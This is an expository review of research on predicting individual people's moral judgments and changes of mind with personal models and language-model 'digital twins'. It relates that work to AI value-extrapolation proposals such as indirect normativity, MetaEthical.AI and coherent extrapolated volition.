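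Models of two different people agreed on 73% of pairs, only about 6 points less than models of the same person from different sessions. But Boerstler and colleagues based the models they compared between people on all of each person's sessions, and the models they compared within a person on single sessions of 60 answers. The single-session models contain more random error, so the gap probably understates how much people's own priorities persist.

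### When somebody else supplies the considerations

These results favour the split assumption for one kind of task. The researchers chose a handful of features, gave both patients a value for each, and asked for an immediate choice. In the second kidney study, half the answers to the repeated cases took six seconds or less. Participants didn't have to think of a consideration, judge an argument or decide when they had thought enough, so differences in those parts of reasoning style, such as how good someone is at thinking of counterexamples, had little chance to affect their choices.

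Keswani and colleagues allowed for more of such differences in their interviews by first asking which features should matter at all. Participants named different ones. Some wanted information missing from the descriptions and said it might change their decision. Others disagreed about what a feature meant. Some took a history of drinking as a sign of how well a patient would look after a new kidney, while others saw it as past conduct that should count against the patient. The two groups might give drinking the same weight in these cases but disagree about a patient who had since recovered.

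While explaining their views, four of the 20 changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant. One had said that a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, but when faced with a difficult pair, began to treat them as a sign of how good the patient's life would be. A model based on the earlier statement would have given working hours a weight of zero even though they had begun to affect the decision.

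## Predicting a person from interviews, past answers and written reasons

The kidney models described each person with a handful of numbers, and the researchers supplied every consideration. A language model can use much more, including a transcript of someone telling their life story. The simplest method is to put what is known about a person into the model's prompt and ask how that person would answer a question. Researchers call the result a *digital twin* if it represents one real individual. They can also train a model on particular people's judgments, or train it on choices from many psychology experiments to teach it how people in general behave.

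A simulation can match a group's behavior, one person's answers or that person's reasoning. Suppose 60% of people in Ben's town would keep their promise on Saturday. A simulation of the town matches the group if about 60% of its simulated residents keep theirs, even if it gets Ben wrong. A digital twin of Ben matches his answers if it predicts what he will do. To match his reasoning, it must also predict which considerations influence him, or how he will respond to an argument he hasn't heard yet.

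Models now simulate groups fairly well. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), only about 6% of the simulated answers to opinion surveys would have to change to match the real distribution, and the model needed no interviews or individual training records.

### A thousand interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attempt to predict individual people's answers. An AI interviewed 1,052 US adults for about two hours each, asking about their lives and their views on society. The participants also took the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. A language model read each transcript and predicted that person's survey answers.

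The 2024 version reported an accuracy of 85%. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, this does not mean that 85% of the predictions were right. It is a normalized figure:

normalized accuracy = share of answers predicted correctly / share of answers the person repeats two weeks later

Simulations given only a person's demographics, such as age and gender, scored about 70% on this measure. Park and colleagues revised the study in November 2026 with a newer language model, Claude Opus 5.5.

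| Basis for the prediction | Correct | Normalized |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The normalized figures look impressive partly because predicting the most common answer for everyone already scores 75%, with no information about the individual. Interviews close half of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency, and interviews plus survey answers close two-thirds. Normalized scores can exceed 100%, since a model can predict people's answers better than their own repeated answers do.

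The gains seem to come mostly from facts about people's lives and opinions. The interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten, and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. The way people talk added little. When Park and colleagues replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%.

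Decision trees, a much simpler method, did about as well as the language model. They got 72.6% of the answers right using demographics and other survey answers. The trees had an advantage because they learned from other participants' answers to the same questions. But they don't use anything like a person's train of thought, so a model can reach this accuracy without one.

Interviews did not help the model predict choices in five economic games played for real money, such as dividing a sum with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, predictions based on interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.27 for predictions based on demographics and 0.28 for guessing the average choice every time. People's own choices two weeks later differed by only 0.21, so they had some consistency that the model did not pick up from what people said about themselves.

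### Digital twins and unfamiliar questions

*Twin-2K-500* (2025) made this kind of research easier by publishing the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions. The questions include personality questionnaires, reasoning tests and economic choices, so the data cover some aspects of reasoning style directly. In the first test, twins built from the data were 72% accurate on questions they had not been given, or 88% after normalization.

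Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on topics from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation. They scored each prediction by its distance from the person's answer. If the twin's answer was 6 and the person's was 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, the accuracy was 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation across people, which shows whether people with higher predicted scores tended to have higher actual scores.

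| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| The question only | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Hundreds of answers improved accuracy by only 0.002 over demographics, a difference that chance could easily produce. They did improve the correlation, though a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4% of the variation between people. Correlation can improve even when accuracy doesn't. Suppose one person rates their lack of control over life at 2 and another at 4. A model that predicts 3 for both and a model that predicts 3 and 5 are each off by one point per person, but only the second puts the two people in the right order.

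The twins resembled one another too much. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, their answers were also closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of the people they represented. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found the same problem in predictions of personality scores. A model can have a low average error by predicting that everyone is near the middle, where most people are.

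Park and colleagues' newer simulations did better on a similar check. Their answers matched the real person's on 73% of survey questions and an impersonal simulation's on 64%. But the two projects used different language models, personal data and questions, so we can't tell which of these made the difference. Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, without much improvement. A plausible reason for the gap between the projects is that the General Social Survey covers religion, family and politics, which people also discuss in interviews, while many of the 19 studies covered topics missing from the twins' data.

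It is also unclear how much personal information a twin needs. In the 19 studies, a summary of about 13,000 characters worked about as well as the full 128,000. But a summary did worse than the full record in the original *Twin-2K-500* test, as *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) points out. That paper suggests that how researchers organize the information also matters, and sorts each person's answers into background, preferences, and how the person approaches choices. The last two categories are close to weights and style settings. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) combines a short description of each person with explicit rules for when that description should change a prediction. The rules carried over to new people and new products only in decisions about prices.

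### Training on one person's judgments

A twin built by prompting relies on what the language model already learned about people in general. The alternative is to train part of the model on the individual. Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026), in *Learning Moral Diversity*, did this with 23 people who had labelled tweets for five moral concerns, such as care and loyalty. For each concern, they marked a tweet as expressing it, expressing its violation, or neither.

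The researchers compared a model that treated everyone alike with two personal versions. The smaller version gave each person three numbers per concern, one for each possible label, and the larger gave each person 771. They scored the models with F1, which rewards finding the labels a person used without adding others. The shared model scored 62.6 out of 100, the version with three numbers 66.8, and the version with 771 numbers 72.8.

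Three numbers therefore produced two-fifths of the improvement. They seem to work much like thresholds for calling something moral, because a simple count of how often each person used each label worked about as well in their place. But one threshold per person would not have been enough, because two of the labellers had similar tendencies on care and opposite ones on fairness.

It is harder to say what the 771 numbers captured. They may reflect subtle differences in how people read moral language, but the labellers saw different sets of tweets, so some may reflect the topics each person was given. The model also had a lot of data, averaging more than 5,000 labelled tweets per person. And recognizing that a tweet appeals to loyalty is a different task from deciding whether loyalty should outweigh other values.

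Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a SEAT*, used far less data to try to capture how people read a text. Five people read 50 comments by Dutch residents on energy policy and noted each comment's sentiment, emotions, argument and topic. They also marked which values each comment expressed, and agreed on these barely more often than chance. Without any information about the reader, a language model predicted which values that reader would mark with an average F1 of 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the model was given all four kinds of the reader's notes on ten comments, including the one whose values it was predicting, the average rose to 0.35. No kind of note reliably improved the predictions on its own.

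This result suggests that how someone interprets a text helps predict which values they see in it. But some of the gain may arise because a summary clarifies a comment's argument for the model, no matter who wrote the summary.

### The same verdict for different reasons

A model can match people's moral verdicts while giving different reasons for them. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026), people and language models judged 500 short moral cases. The best models matched the majority verdict about 88% of the time. For cases that called for a judgment of right or wrong, the people and models also chose from a list of ten principles, such as harm, honesty and keeping promises.

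The researchers measured the overlap between two sets of principles by dividing the number in both by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.69 between two leading models, 0.42 between two people, and 0.35 between a person and a model. So people who usually agree on the verdict often cite different principles, and the models reproduce little of that variety. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found something similar in 1,618 real dilemmas from Reddit. The ten most common values made up 82% of the values models mentioned, but only 35% of the values people mentioned. The models matched the split of human opinion well only when nearly everyone agreed.

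Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared how people and five language models judged a doctor who discovers fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The models ranked the doctor's moral character across the four options much as people did. But people did not think a doctor who reported the fraud was any keener to help others than one who stayed silent, while every model did, by 0.65 to 3.52 points on a six-point scale.

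The models' ratings also hardly depended on whom they were simulating. Changing a simulated person's age by about 16 years moved the ratings by at most 0.22 points, and usually by less than 0.10. Whether the simulated person was a student made a similarly small difference. Wu and Dreher did not have the ages of individual human participants, so they couldn't check whether age affects real people's ratings more.

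Other characteristics can matter more. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) had language models with invented personas argue about everyday dilemmas. The personas' political ideology and personality affected their first judgments and how often they reached agreement. But the personas did not correspond to real people, so the debates can't show whether a simulated conservative changes her mind when a particular real conservative would.

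### Predicting a change of mind

Most of these studies test whether a model matches a group's or an individual's answers. Li, Mo and colleagues (*HugAgent*, 2025) test whether a model can match an individual's reasons and response to new information. They interviewed 54 people about healthcare, surveillance cameras and housing rules. Each person rated their support for a policy from 1 to 10 and the importance of various reasons from 1 to 5. Each then said how both sets of ratings would change if the facts were different, for instance if camera footage were kept for only two days and checked only after a problem.

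This is a small-scale version of the updating model. A prediction counted as correct if it was within two points on the longer scale or one point on the shorter one. The best language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, predicted 68.6% of the updated ratings correctly, compared with 58.2% for always giving the most common response. People who answered again two weeks later matched their own earlier answers 85.7% of the time, though only 13 people provided usable repeat answers. The model closed about 38% of the gap between the most-common-response baseline and people's own consistency.

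Li and colleagues also varied the information they gave another model, GPT-4o.

| Information about the person | Updated ratings predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Demographics only | 39.8% |
| Another participant's answers on the same topic | 39.3% |
| The person's own answers on a different topic | 44.6% |
| The person's own answers on the same topic | 63.1% |

A person's conversation about surveillance did very little to help the model predict how the same person would think about housing. If the model had learned the person's general reasoning style, the conversation should have helped more. Li and colleagues conclude that the model matches material within a topic and does not pick up how the person reasons.

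Another possible explanation for the result is that people reason differently about different topics. Flores argued that different situations bring out different styles, and Ben might have one threshold for surveillance and another for housing. Knowing one would then be little help in predicting the other, even with a perfect model. Researchers could check this without a language model by testing whether people who readily change their minds on one topic also do so on others.

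On healthcare, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a person's rating would change only 49% of the time, but it got the direction of a change right 89% of the time. With Ana and Ben, it would have predicted that the argument about the other helpers counts against the promise, but it could not have reliably predicted whether the argument was strong enough to change either of their minds, because that depends on their thresholds.

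Since the participants only imagined the new facts, their real reactions might differ. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used actual changes of mind from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. The researchers paired 3,016 successful replies with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. Eight language models judged whether each reply had worked and were right 54% to 59% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

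The models had no information about the people beyond their posts, so this mainly tests whether models can predict what persuades people in general. Some persuasive replies may also have failed because the poster never read them. But the models made systematic errors. They favoured replies that stayed close to the original post, while people were more likely to change their minds after a reply that brought in new material. The models also agreed with one another much more than with people. An AI that used such a model as the shared reasoning would make similar mistakes about everybody.

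### A person's process or a summary of it

A future twin that predicted all of Ben's answers, including his changes of mind, might be a *process model*, which reproduces the steps by which he reaches a conclusion, or it might only summarize where those steps usually lead. Psychologists are debating the same question about Centaur, a language model that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* and trained on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments.

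Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from the choices that person has already made in the experiment. In all but one experiment, it predicted new participants' choices better than models psychologists had designed for the task. It typically assigned a probability of about 64% to the choice a person made, compared with 57% for the specialized models. It also predicted behaviour in kinds of experiment that were not in its training data, including one on moral decisions.

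Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, object that predicting the next choice can be too easy. For example, a person chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The left one pays out more often for the first 50 rounds and the right one after that. She plays the left machine for 55 rounds, notices the change, and plays the right one for the remaining 45. A model that always predicts she will repeat her last choice is right on 98 of the 99 rounds after the first. But if the model has to continue from its own choices, it plays the left machine forever, because it has learned nothing about how she responds to winning and losing.

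When Namazova and colleagues ran Centaur on its own choices in a task like this, it adapted to the change only weakly, and in some runs not at all. Llama, the language model Binz and colleagues had used to build Centaur, was worse at predicting the next choice but adapted more realistically. Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur on its own choices, in another slot-machine task, and reported that it won about as much as people did and explored the options to a similar degree. But Namazova and colleagues found that in the same kind of task, Centaur, unlike people, did not explore more when it had more rounds left.

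*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects more broadly that Centaur models behaviour without cognition and would probably fit any sufficiently regular data. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise criticizes the inference that a model that matches people's behaviour shares their mental mechanisms. By contrast, *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports that theories developed from Centaur's simulated choices can also hold for humans. This is evidence that Centaur has learned real patterns in how people choose, but a good summary of their choices would contain those patterns too.

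One way to test whether a twin has learned how a person reasons, or only what she concludes, is to change the order of the arguments. When Ana's threshold rose after each revision, her verdict depended on which of two arguments she heard first. A twin that has learned only her usual verdict will predict it in both orders, but one that has learned how she reaches her verdicts should predict the reversal before she hears the arguments in the new order. The twin should also have to work from its own predictions of her earlier reactions, because correcting it after every step would hide mistakes, as it did with the slot machines.

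A twin could pass this test without thinking as Ana does in every detail. It would pass with only her two weights, her threshold and the rule for raising it, which fit on a single line. To find out how much detail matters, researchers could give different twins increasing amounts of information about her, from a few numbers to a one-page summary to a full transcript, and compare how well they predict her responses to new arguments. If the summary works as well as the transcript, it contains everything the twin could use from the transcript.

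The comparisons by Park and by Peng come close to this, but they concern survey answers. *HugAgent* offers a hint about changes of mind, since giving models more of a person's interview barely improved their predictions of the person's updated ratings. A few remarks may be enough to show how someone will respond, or the models may have missed what the rest of the interview revealed. The second explanation is more likely while the models' predictions remain so far below people's own consistency.

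## How much of the person must still be simulated

If Ana's two weights, her threshold and the rule for raising it predicted all her verdicts, an AI would not need to simulate anything else about her. Researchers can test whether such a short description works for real people by starting with the simplest model and adding to it only when it fails.

### Four levels of model

| Model | What the AI must know about Ben | What the model gets wrong | Finding that would justify the next level |
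|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reasoning and personal weights | His choices in a few dozen cases | People with equal weights who react differently to the same argument | Such people keep reacting differently, and their past reactions predict their new ones |
| The same, with fixed style settings | His reactions to strong and weak arguments on many topics | Changes in how he reasons | His settings shift by more than measurement error, or the order of the arguments changes his verdict |
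| The same, with a rule for how settings change | Those reactions again, before and after he changes his mind | Arguments and memories that come to him unprompted | People with the same settings and rule diverge when they think alone |
| Step-by-step run of his thinking | Long records of his thinking or, at the extreme, a brain scan | Whatever its level of detail leaves out | A more detailed run predicts his later views better |

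A more detailed model is better only if it predicts new answers better. It can fail to do so because it has too little data, which may have happened with some of the personal models of Moral Machine answers. So when two levels of detail predict equally well, that doesn't prove the simpler one is complete.

There is direct evidence that people's settings change. In *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025), 2,328 people faced a series of dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one choice and cost–benefit reasoning favoured the other. After each choice, they learned its outcome. Over 13 choices, they came to rely more on whichever approach had produced better outcomes.

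How much someone trusts moral rules may therefore partly reflect how rules have worked out for them. Suppose Priya and Quentin both start by relying on costs and benefits half the time. After each good result, Priya closes 10% of the gap between her current reliance and 100%, while Quentin closes 5%. After 13 good results, she relies on costs and benefits 87% of the time and he does so 74% of the time. After 50, both are above 95%. An AI that assumed they had the same learning rate would be wrong about them for a while but nearly right in the end. This convergence depends on a steady run of good results, though, and someone who is only reflecting gets no results to learn from.

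*Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* describes two rules this kind of learning could follow. People might attach a value directly to each approach, so that any bad outcome lowers their trust in it. Or they might learn what each approach usually leads to, which would let them discount a bad outcome caused by a rare accident. To distinguish the two rules, the experiment has each participant make 125 choices.

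The rule may be compact. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* reports that networks with often only one to four units predicted individual humans' and animals' choices in six reward-learning tasks better than standard models did. Each unit holds a number that changes from trial to trial. For humans, a few hundred trials per person were enough, with help from other participants' data, but the tasks did not require anyone to think of an argument.

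An updating model takes an argument as given and calculates its effect on Ben, but it doesn't predict which arguments he will think of. If he spends a week alone, the AI has to predict those too, and they may depend on a quarrel he had at nineteen. A step-by-step simulation has to produce his next thought as well as his reaction to it.

The nearest thing available today is a language model simulating Ben, and even one step is hard to simulate. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, such as a universal basic income, before and after they read three Reddit comments on each topic. Six language models then simulated each participant. Given each person's real starting view, the most accurate model missed the final view by an average of 0.64 points on a five-point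 scale, and five of the six showed no significant overall lean in either direction.

The simulated participants changed their views more often than the real ones, but by less. Their rankings of how convincing the comments were had almost no relation to the real participants' rankings, which suggests that the models were not reproducing the reasons for the changes. All six models failed when they also had to guess the participants' starting views. In a longer simulation, every step after the first starts from the model's own output. Pohl and colleagues call the resulting risk *simulation drift*.

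Language models also tend to slip out of a role. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes research in which a model drifted from its instructions within eight rounds of conversation, possibly because the instructions have less influence as the conversation grows. Training on records of real speakers helps. In *Point of Order* (2025), it cut the average change in the simulated speakers' recognizability by more than a third. Many of them became more recognizable as the simulation went on, but not necessarily more accurate, since a caricature is also easy to recognize.

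### How errors add up

Suppose Ben's reflection takes 50 steps, and the AI predicts each one correctly with probability 0.97, independently of the others. The chance that it gets the whole path right is

0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22

A model that is almost always right about the next step is therefore usually wrong somewhere along the path. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for how many steps it takes for the chance of a perfect record to fall to s, when each step is right with probability p:

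number of steps = ln(s) / ln(p)

If the AI is right 97% of the time at each step, its chance of having got every step right drops below one half at the 23rd step. To have a 90% chance of getting all 50 steps right, it would need to be right 99.8% of the time at each step.

Current models are far from being able to retrace a person's reasoning step by step. The best model in *HugAgent* is 68.6% accurate on updated ratings, which would give it a 15% chance of getting five independent steps in a row right. But people's own consistency is 85.7%, which gives only a 46% chance over five steps. Ben might not retrace his own path if he started again, so it would be unreasonable to demand that a model do so.

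The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same from step to step and that a single error makes the whole task fail. Sinha and colleagues make both assumptions only for illustration, and their experiments show how the first can fail. When they had language models look up numbers and keep a running total, the models were more likely to make a mistake if their earlier answers contained mistakes. Using larger models did not solve the problem, but models that reason at length before answering largely avoided it, and one, GPT-5, carried out more than 2,100 steps in one go.

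Nobody has the procedure that would reproduce Ben's reasoning. An AI can reliably follow a long procedure, but if the procedure is slightly wrong, the AI will simulate him inaccurately even if it follows every step correctly.

Errors about a person are also unlikely to be independent. If the AI puts Ben's threshold at 80% when it is 90%, it will make the same mistake about every argument that falls between the two and none about the others. Correlated errors like these can raise the share of people whose whole path the AI predicts correctly. If it models 97% of people perfectly and gets the other 3% wrong at every step, its accuracy per step is still 97%, but it predicts the whole path correctly for 97% of people, instead of the 22% expected with independent errors.

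The chance of getting the whole path right also rises if fewer steps depend on the person. If shared reasoning handles 45 of the 50 steps without error and only five require a prediction about Ben in particular, the chance is 0.97⁵, or 86%.

### When a wrong step doesn't matter

To act on Ben's extrapolated volition, an AI needs his conclusion, and it can reach the right conclusion by a wrong path. Suppose the simulated Ben leaves the real Ben's path with probability 0.03 at each step, and once off it has a 20% chance per step of returning, perhaps because a forgotten objection comes up again. In the long run, the share of the time he is on the path is

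0.20 / (0.20 + 0.03) ≈ 0.87

After 50 steps, the simulated Ben has the right view 87% of the time, although the chance that he never left the path is only 22%.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020), a theoretical paper on programs that learn by copying an expert, likewise attributes compounding errors to an inability to recover from a mistake. If the simulated Ben can never recover, about 25 of his 50 steps will be wrong on average, compared with 1.5 if each mistake affects only one step.

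Reflection probably corrects some errors better than others. If the AI wrongly predicts that Ben will misremember a fact, the fact will probably come up again, and reflection can then correct the error. But if the AI leaves out the friend who once let him down, she may never come up later in the simulation.

The real Ben's ability to recover doesn't guarantee that an imitation can. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that an imitator's errors can grow exponentially with the length of a task even when the system it controls is stable. For instance, Ben might recover from a bad argument by talking to his sister, but a model trained without examples of him in difficulty might not have learned that he does this.

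Errors also matter less if many paths lead to the same conclusion. In Freivogel's simulations of reflective equilibrium, roughly 40 sets of starting views typically led to each endpoint. If the AI has a 22% chance of following the right path, and 90% of its wrong paths reach the same conclusion, its chance of getting the conclusion right is 0.22 + 0.78 × 0.9, or 92%. If only half of the wrong paths do, as expected from guessing on a yes-or-no question, the chance is 61%.

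When simulated people agree, the simulator may be the cause. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses the view that a language model talking without a human partner settles into whatever character its training reinforced most. If one model plays both Ana and Ben for simulated decades, they may come to agree because both are turning into that character. Researchers could check this by repeating the simulation with differently trained models. They could also see whether the real Ana and Ben move towards the predicted endpoint over a few months.

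### What designers have proposed

*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) defines an AI's goal through a procedure that takes a model of a human, places it in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources, and adopts whatever values the person eventually decides on. "Indirect normativity" is Nick Bostrom's term for giving an AI a procedure for working out what is valuable instead of a list of values.

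Because the proposal doesn't divide the person into weights and style settings, it can't leave out a setting that nobody thought of. But it also keeps all the person's biases, and it puts the person in surroundings so strange that they might change for bad reasons. Christiano did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, but he believed it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results.

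Defining a goal this way doesn't commit the AI to running the simulation. It can estimate what the person would decide, as an engineer can estimate how much weight a bridge will hold without loading it until it collapses. In *Indirect decision theory*, part of a collection of his writing on Arbital, Christiano expects an AI that is unsure what someone would conclude to act sensibly given that uncertainty. But designers still have to decide how good the estimate must be, and a model with a few settings might be good enough.

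MetaEthical.AI, a proposal from 2019, began with something more compact, a person's decision algorithm. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the adult brains in it. For each brain, the AI looks for the algorithm that best compresses the brain's behaviour while making the person as rational as possible. The algorithm includes *higher-order criteria*, the person's standards for choosing what to value and how to make decisions.

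The author had earlier tried to extract these criteria and work out their implications directly, which would be a kind of updating model in which the person's criteria supply the rule for change. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* explains that the plan changed because the brain now seemed "sufficiently messy" that the AI could only simulate many possible continuations of a person and combine the values they arrive at. A continuation counts for more if it is likely, if it satisfies the person's higher-order criteria well, and if its values have not changed for unrelated reasons.

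A commenter objected that one person's bias may be another's taste, and that much of what makes people unique lies in their distortions. The author replied that a change in values is a distortion only if it doesn't come from satisfying the person's own higher-order criteria. On this test, the six flights of stairs distorted Kim's view of promises, because presumably none of her criteria makes stairs relevant to how much a promise matters. Clara's trust in vivid stories would not count as a distortion, since she has thought about it and approves.

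The test works only if people have such criteria and an AI can find them. The author's change of plan suggests this may be hard, but it was based on a judgment about brains, not a measurement. Nobody had extracted one person's criteria and found that they predicted that person's changes of mind poorly.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper names three quantities that help determine when a more detailed simulation would be useful. One of them, *spread*, is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated volition is. Someone may have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow because the outcome is random, because it depends on facts the AI doesn't know, or because working it out would take too much computation. More detail about the person reduces only the spread that comes from missing facts.

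*Muddle* is self-contradiction. For example, Fred won't want a banana if he gets one, but he will complain if he doesn't. A perfect simulation of Fred would reproduce this contradiction.

*Distance* measures how hard a volition would be to explain to the person's present self. It also depends on how firm the AI's steps to that volition were. A better model of the person could make those steps firmer, but it wouldn't help ordinary Joe understand what his idealized self, galaxy Joe, has come to value.

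Idealizing someone can reduce or increase spread, the unpredictability of what they would choose. In Yudkowsky's example, a person can't decide between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City but would predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. But if someone is unsure what kind of person to become, millions of their later decisions may be unpredictable, because they all depend on that choice.

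Yudkowsky wanted each person's model to have only as much detail as the question requires. He thought most fine details might just add to the spread, or might not agree with other people's volitions closely enough to affect what the AI does. Ben's threshold could strongly affect whether he drives his neighbour to hospital but hardly affect whether humanity wants a cure for malaria.

### Asking, stopping early and reporting a range

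When spread and muddle are too high, a young AI of the kind Yudkowsky describes leaves the problem pending and either calls a programmer, suspends itself, or shuts down. Where the future depends on decisions that people have not yet made, it keeps their options open. An AI could do several other things before resorting to a fuller simulation.

The most obvious way to limit these errors is to ask Ben. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes a similar method called DAgger, in which engineers let a robot act, ask an expert what it should have done in the situations it reached, and train it again with the answers. An AI could predict Ben's reactions to ten arguments, ask him for his real view, and start the next ten from there. At 97% accuracy per step, it would get each stretch of ten entirely right 74% of the time, and mistakes would not carry over into the next. Pohl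 and colleagues' results support this approach, because their simulations worked much better when they started from people's real views.

But the robot's expert can say what to do from any position, while Ben can answer only from where he is. If the AI asks how he would respond to an argument after twenty more years of reflection, today's Ben can only guess. Asking also takes up his time and may change him. It may not help even in theory. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* finds that being able to question the expert doesn't improve the best worst-case guarantee.

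Another option is to extrapolate less far. Yudkowsky thought that a person helping a friend should not go beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at extrapolating each other and too fond of interfering. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. Yudkowsky did not apply the same rule to AI, which he thought needed different precautions. He also wanted extrapolation to go far enough to reveal which of today's ordinary practices people will come to see as crimes, as they did with slavery. An AI that stopped after ten steps would make fewer errors about Ben but might never discover this.

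*Indirect decision theory* suggests reducing the amount of reflection needed by asking how good a person would judge an action to be after reflection, instead of a whole possible world. Someone might have to become a very different person to evaluate an entire future, but can judge an action while staying closer to who they are now. They still have to understand the action's consequences, though only as well as the AI does. This approach suits a choice like Ben's on Saturday better than a decision that would fix the course of the next thousand years, because judging that decision largely means judging the world it leads to.

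Finally, the AI can report a range. Suppose it estimates Ben's threshold at 90%, with a standard error of 10 points. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is a 93% chance that an argument he finds 75% convincing will fail to move him. If he finds the argument 85% convincing, the chance is 69%. The AI could act on the first prediction and treat the second as unsettled.

These percentages cover errors in measuring Ben's threshold, but not the possibility that he doesn't use one. Running a thousand versions of him would not reveal that mistake if they all assumed a threshold. Researchers can test the AI's confidence on short-term predictions by checking whether events it gives a 93% chance happen about 93% of the time, but they can't do this for its predictions about fifty years of reflection.

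Sometimes a range of possible choices is enough for the AI to act on. If some versions of Ben would drive the neighbour to hospital and others would help the friend move, nearly all of them might be glad if the AI called a taxi for the neighbour.

### More detail does not require a conscious copy

If researchers showed that no short list of settings predicts Ben well, that wouldn't by itself mean that an AI has to create a conscious copy of him, with the danger of harming it. They would also have to show that only a step-by-step simulation would work, that it would have to follow something as fine-grained as his neurons, and that it would be conscious.

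The first claim doesn't follow from the failure of a short list, because the AI could use a longer one. Ren and colleagues' model with 771 numbers per person for each moral concern was no closer to being a person than their model with three. Ben's diary, which can't suffer, would add far more detail about him.

The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a run can be step by step without being fine-grained. The networks in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* update after every choice, and some have only one unit. A run of Ben's reflection might track his arguments, doubts and changes of mind without representing any brain cells.

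Philosophers dispute the third claim. Some think a sufficiently accurate simulation of a brain would be conscious, while others hold that running a program is never enough to produce a mind.

Whether an AI is creating anyone depends on the computation it performs with the facts it has about Ben. The number of facts is a poor guide, because the shared reasoning might be conscious however short the list is.

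No copy of a person would predict that person perfectly, so perfect accuracy can't be the reason for making one. Yudkowsky points out that quantum events would make a simulated person diverge from the real one, however much computing power was available. He therefore aimed to predict only the predictable features of a person's volition, and only as accurately as the purpose required.

If models of Ben kept improving as researchers added detail, down to individual neurons, that would be evidence that a copy might be necessary.
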